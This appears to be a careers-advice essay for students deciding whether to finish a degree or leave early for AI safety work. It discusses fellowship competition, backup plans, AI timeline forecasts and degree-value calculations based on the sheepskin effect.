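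Competition is severe, however. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, it received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers, or roughly 5.5%. Some applicants clearly fell below the minimum standard, but even among the 1,059 who reached the final stage, only about 11% got an offer. Admission remains difficult even though the programme is growing, from 98 fellows in summer 2025 to a planned 120 in summer 2026. These figures cover one programme, mostly for research, and policy fellowships may be more or less selective.

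Applications also take time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours applying to MATS, including a three-hour work test near the end, without getting an offer. Much of the general application could be reused for other fellowships, which reduces the time needed to apply to several.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a similar account by a more successful applicant. He had just graduated in maths and computer science, with no machine learning on his CV, when he applied for autumn 2026. Eight of the nine MATS research groups he chose turned him down, as did two other fellowships, but OpenAI's safety team accepted him. He spent 35 to 40 hours on the application and thinks about 24 would have been enough. He advises others to apply even if they feel unqualified, which is reasonable because the first stage takes about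 two hours. But he was hardly a typical beginner, since he had written three research papers and was doing an internship at a large technology company.

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Some of them would probably have found such work anyway, since MATS chooses people who already look promising. The fellowship pays a $19,200 stipend and provides housing and food, so students without savings can afford to take part. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026.

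### What if there are no offers?

With acceptance rates like these, most applicants will need a backup plan. Years ago, in *Towards Better EA Career Advice*, lexande complained that 80,000 Hours offered almost no concrete advice on backup plans, even though it recommended careers so competitive that most readers would end up following theirs. lexande argued that good advice on backups would help these readers directly and make ambitious people more willing to take risks. lexande also reported that many friends felt demoralised after reading the site.

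80,000 Hours replied that it asked people to prepare a less competitive "Plan B" and a "Plan Z" for getting back on their feet if everything went wrong, such as moving back in with parents or returning to last summer's deli job. lexande answered that many people don't have those options, and that the deli might not hire them. 80,000 Hours also said it had chosen to focus on filling a small number of important jobs because others already offered general careers advice. That was a defensible use of a small staff, but it didn't help the students that effective altruism groups were sending to the site for general advice.

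Todd now says, in advice he gave to 80,000 Hours, that people who get no offers should spend one or two years learning a skill that AI organisations need, whether at a start-up, in government or by working on a different problem. Others can help from their current jobs by donating, explaining the risks to people or building political support for a pause in AI development.

There is a case for building career capital elsewhere first, even for a student who already has an offer. *The career and the community* argues that most effective altruists should do this, because a new graduate takes up a supervisor's time and may need six months to two years to become useful. It calls that estimate "very uninformed", and the case was stronger in 2019, when fewer people expected AGI within a few years.

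Todd's answer still leaves the student to find the other job, at a time when employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. A backup plan therefore needs to include actual applications, made in the same season as the ambitious ones. The graduate who joined OpenAI's safety team through MATS had a master's place at Carnegie Mellon, which he could have taken if the ninth research group had also rejected him.

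## Is it worth finishing a degree if AI may transform the world within a few years?

A student who started a degree in autumn 2026 will usually graduate in 2029 or 2030. Some forecasters expect AI to have transformed the world by then. In May 2026, Todd told 80,000 Hours that he thinks about the future in terms of three scenarios:

- **Fast.** AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years. AI then speeds up its own development, and AGI arrives between about 2028 and 2030.
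- **Medium.** Bottlenecks, such as slower growth in computing power, delay automated research until the early 2030s. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from the same month, Todd said very powerful AI might then arrive by the end of the decade.
- **Slow.** Current methods run out of steam or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades. Todd thinks this is looking less and less likely.

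Some people argue that everyone should act as if the fast scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would count for more. Todd thinks students have a reason to plan for a slightly later transformation. They can do very little by 2029, but someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. People who are already established have less to gain from waiting and can concentrate on the fast scenario.

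A person's impact in a given year is their ability to help multiplied by the leverage of work on AI that year. It peaks when the percentage growth in ability has slowed to match the percentage fall in leverage. Todd describes the best year as the point where the rising curve for ability crosses the falling curve for leverage. This isn't quite right, because ability and leverage have no common unit, so where the curves cross depends on how they are drawn.

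Suppose leverage falls by 20% a year, while a student's ability grows by 40% in the first year, 30% in the second and 20% in the third. The student's yearly impact rises by 12%, then by 4%, and then falls by 4%, so it is highest after two years. (Over a whole year, it takes 25% growth to cancel out a 20% fall. The two percentages match exactly only over very short periods.)

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that people who can immediately do direct work on preventing AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research is automated soon. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI, leverage is probably highest if automation takes more than ten years. Few undergraduates are ready to do direct work immediately, so the case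 for rushing is weaker for them than for experienced researchers.

### What the latest forecasts say

Forecast timelines have become much shorter since Todd gave those interviews. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its latest update on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, meaning one so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

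Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this a less than 4% chance of happening by November.

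These estimates are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong. Their forecasts have also moved a lot in one year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would choose over all their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. A student who had made a plan based on the August forecast would have needed to revise it by November.

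Other evidence points to slower progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, which they raised to about 75% in July. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He wrote this before METR's report, but his main argument still applies that nobody should plan around a single date, because well-informed people disagree so much.

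Students also have reason to plan beyond the arrival of AGI. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that some of the most useful years will probably come after AGI arrives, and that everyone should plan for at least five or ten years. If the November forecast is right, five years looks more reasonable than ten, and even a five-year plan assumes that people can still do useful work once AI is better at research than they are.

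### How much does preparation have to add?

In *How to get good at something useful*, the career capital chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, Todd shows that preparation can be worthwhile even with a five-year horizon. Someone who spends one year becoming 30% more productive for the next four would produce 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of work, compared with 5 if they had started immediately.

The guide gives only this example, but it generalizes. If someone studies for n of the next T years, and this raises their later output by a proportion g, they produce (T − n)(1 + g) instead of T. Studying is therefore better if g is greater than n/(T − n). Over five years, one year of study has to raise later output by more than 25%, and two years by more than 67%.

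Todd roughly estimated on the podcast that a year of training that brings a 20% gain makes up for the time it takes in four or five years, so it is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon. But it takes five years of work after the training to make up for that year, or six years in total, which is longer than the horizon.

To apply this to degrees, the guide uses earnings as an approximate measure of career capital. American college graduates earn around 50% more than people who stopped at high school. With a 50% gain, studying is worthwhile if it takes less than a third of the horizon, so a four-year degree needs a horizon of more than 12 years.

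That calculation is for someone who hasn't started a degree. Students partway through have already spent some of the time, and most of the reward is still to come. Bryan Caplan explains in *The Present Value of a Sheepskin*, a post in his newsletter Bet On It, that a typical year of education pays very little and that most of the financial benefit comes from finishing. Economists call this the sheepskin effect, after the material once used for diplomas. Isegoria's *Over 60% of the education premium* (2026) quotes his explanation that employers take quitting as a bad sign. *Hail the Almighty Diploma*, an article for people who educate themselves, draws on Caplan's work and puts the value of the final year of college at twice that of the first three combined.

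If the whole degree adds 50%, and two-thirds of that comes in the final year, the rule gives the following horizons. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Caplan published these horizons, which are calculated from those two figures.

| Years left | Gain from finishing | Horizon needed with no useful work while studying | Horizon needed with a quarter of full output while studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 4.5 years | 3.6 years |
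| 2 | 35% | 7.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 42% | 10.1 years | 8.3 years |
| 4 | 50% | 12 years | 10 years |

The last column allows for useful work during the degree. If a student produces a share s of what they would produce in a full-time job, the gain only has to exceed n(1 − s)/(T − n). Doing full-time research for three months every summer would make s about a quarter. The Harvard graduate raised his s by choosing an undemanding major to make time for AI safety.

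A student who will graduate in summer 2027 has only about half a year left, so finishing is worthwhile even with a horizon of little more than two years. According to the table, leaving is the better choice for a first-year student with a five-year horizon, provided they have a useful job to go to.

### How far can a student trust these numbers?

The earnings figures are the weakest part. In Bet On It's *The Case Against Education Makes the WSJ*, Caplan compares full-time workers aged 25 to 34 and finds that graduates earned 50% more than high school graduates in 2010 and 55% more in 2021. But he says much of the difference exists because people who graduate tend to be more able to begin with. 80,000 Hours says in its college article that researchers widely agree college still boosts earnings significantly after allowing for this. If the true gain were half as large, a student with one year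 left would need a horizon of 8 years, and one with four years left would need 20.

The sheepskin effect might also be larger than the table assumes. Caplan analysed a large American survey for Econlib (2013) and found that an ordinary year of education added 2.2% to earnings, while a four-year degree added 45.7% over high school. He called this result far more extreme than any other he could recall. On those figures, it would be worth finishing the final year with a horizon of about three years.

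The value of finishing a degree also depends on why degrees raise pay. If a diploma mainly reassures employers, it helps a student do more good only where employers ask for one. It may make little difference to a research programme that judges applicants by their projects, but a government department may reject anyone without a degree, which would make the final year worth far more than 29% to someone who wants to work there.

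The calculation also assumes that a student who leaves starts useful work immediately, which most won't. If it takes a year to find a suitable job, a student with a year left loses nothing by graduating first. AI safety fellowships are competitive, so this delay probably matters more than the exact size of the graduate premium.

Finally, the rule treats every year as equally important. Multiplier, a blog on AI policy, gives the example of a two-year master's in public policy that makes someone 40% more effective. If transformative AI is seven years away, doing the master's and starting work immediately are equally good under the rule. The blog then weights the years by how many of the important decisions about AI they will contain, using rough estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He expects 15% of the importance to fall before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and the rest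 later. With these weights, the master's comes out ahead because it takes up only the less important early years.

But the answer reverses when Multiplier also counts work before 2029 as three times as valuable as work between 2029 and 2036, on the grounds that fewer people work on the problem now and it is clearer what to do. Multiplier says its multipliers may be "totally wrong". With Greenblatt's estimates, the master's gains 18 (40% of 45) and loses 15 times the multiplier, so it is a net loss whenever early work is more than 1.2 times as valuable as later work. A student who is unsure whether the right multiplier is 1 or 3 can't settle the question with this calculation.

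### One first-year student's calculation

A first-year university student has tried to make the decision by assigning points to each outcome. He or she could move into technical AI safety research as fast as possible, or stay at university, build foundations and help to bring others into the field. The student considers short and medium timelines about equally likely, and gives the options these values:

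| | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move into research now | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Stay and build foundations | 0 | 50 | 25 |

By the student's numbers, staying in the degree is clearly the better choice, and would remain so until the student was about 91% confident in short timelines. The student says the numbers are made up and invites readers to substitute their own.

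The result depends almost entirely on the 50 points the student assigns to staying under medium timelines. If staying is worth 10 points instead, the student should leave once the chance of short timelines passes 62%. If it is worth only 3, or 50% more than leaving, the threshold falls to 17%. The graduate earnings premium in the guide is also 50%, whereas the student's numbers make staying 25 times as valuable as leaving.

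Todd's estimate that experience can multiply someone's impact by 10 to 100 is not good evidence for the larger ratio, because he was comparing a new graduate with someone who had worked in government for ten years. A person who leaves university early can gain ten years' experience too, unless the lack of a degree shuts them out. The student's table therefore attributes to university a lot of growth that would happen anyway. On the other hand, it assigns no value to staying if timelines are short, although students can do research, campaign or organise a society during their degree.

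Ord's approach is less sensitive to guesses like these. He thought there was about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so he guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to have an effect would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. One critic replied that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less likely to be useful if AI arrives soon. That is a reason for students to do some immediately useful work alongside their degree, which doesn't require leaving it.

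Another argument for long preparation comes from card games, where a player who can win only by drawing one particular card should play as if it will come. Today's students will have time to become influential if companies or governments slow AI down, so they should prepare for that possibility even if it isn't the most likely one. The November forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, so it doesn't count against this argument.

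The length of the slowdown matters, however. Todd thinks even a pause of a year or two would be very helpful. A two-year pause would extend a five-year horizon to seven, which almost justifies finishing for someone with two years left but is far too little for someone with four. A pause is also unlikely unless people build support for it soon, which students can help do while still enrolled.

### Leaving, or taking a break

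When friends asked the Harvard graduate whether they should drop out, he answered, "Drop out to do what?" He encouraged them to go if they had a full-time role in AI safety, but hesitated if they planned to study alone and look for a job. He thinks university is a good place to wait, since students can learn and keep applying without leaving a gap on their CVs. Leaving was unusual even among students who took the risk seriously. He estimated that around ten students in Boston had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years, while more than 100 there were considering work on AI safety.

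The decision was harder for another student, who had finished one year of a computer science degree. The student wanted to leave to work on AI safety in some general role but had no concrete plan, and admitted that the belief in short timelines behind the decision wasn't well thought out. A stronger reason to leave was that the student's effort on the course had already fallen from about 65% of the maximum to 40%, and was heading for 15%. Someone who barely studies wouldn't lose much education by leaving. But they can still get most of the sheepskin effect by passing, so an easier course or a lighter load is worth trying first.

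80,000 Hours' college article gives similar advice. It recommends that people who think they have found something better than college usually start college anyway, do the project on the side, and leave if it takes off, ideally with the option to return. Bill Gates did this. The article makes exceptions for people who would probably drop out anyway, people with an urgent chance to do good, and the rare people who have found a better way to build career capital. It also points to an essay by Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher who didn't attend college.

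The option to return removes much of the risk of leaving. In the first-year student's table, someone who leaves for good gets 5 points if AI arrives soon but only 2 if it doesn't. Someone who takes a year's leave for a real job gets most of the 5, and can come back for most of the benefits of the degree if AI takes longer. Before accepting an offer, students should therefore ask their university how long they can stay away and whether they would keep their funding and credits. They may never use the option. The Multiplier post, for example, was written by someone on a four-year leave from a master's who doesn't expect to go back.

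For international students, the decision may depend on immigration rules. The Harvard graduate thinks he would probably have dropped out by his third year if he had been American, but he needed a bachelor's degree to stay in the country. Student visas generally depend on enrolment, so even a short leave can mean going home. International students should consult their university's international office before taking leave, and may do better to look for research that counts towards their degree.

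In the online discussion *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a person who had left university because of AI advised others not to leave for that reason alone, since AI might arrive much later than people expect. They thought students who wanted to leave anyway should do so in their first year, when they have the least to lose. The table also supports leaving early rather than late, since a first-year student who leaves avoids three or four more years of study, while a final-year student saves only a few months and loses most of the degree's benefit.
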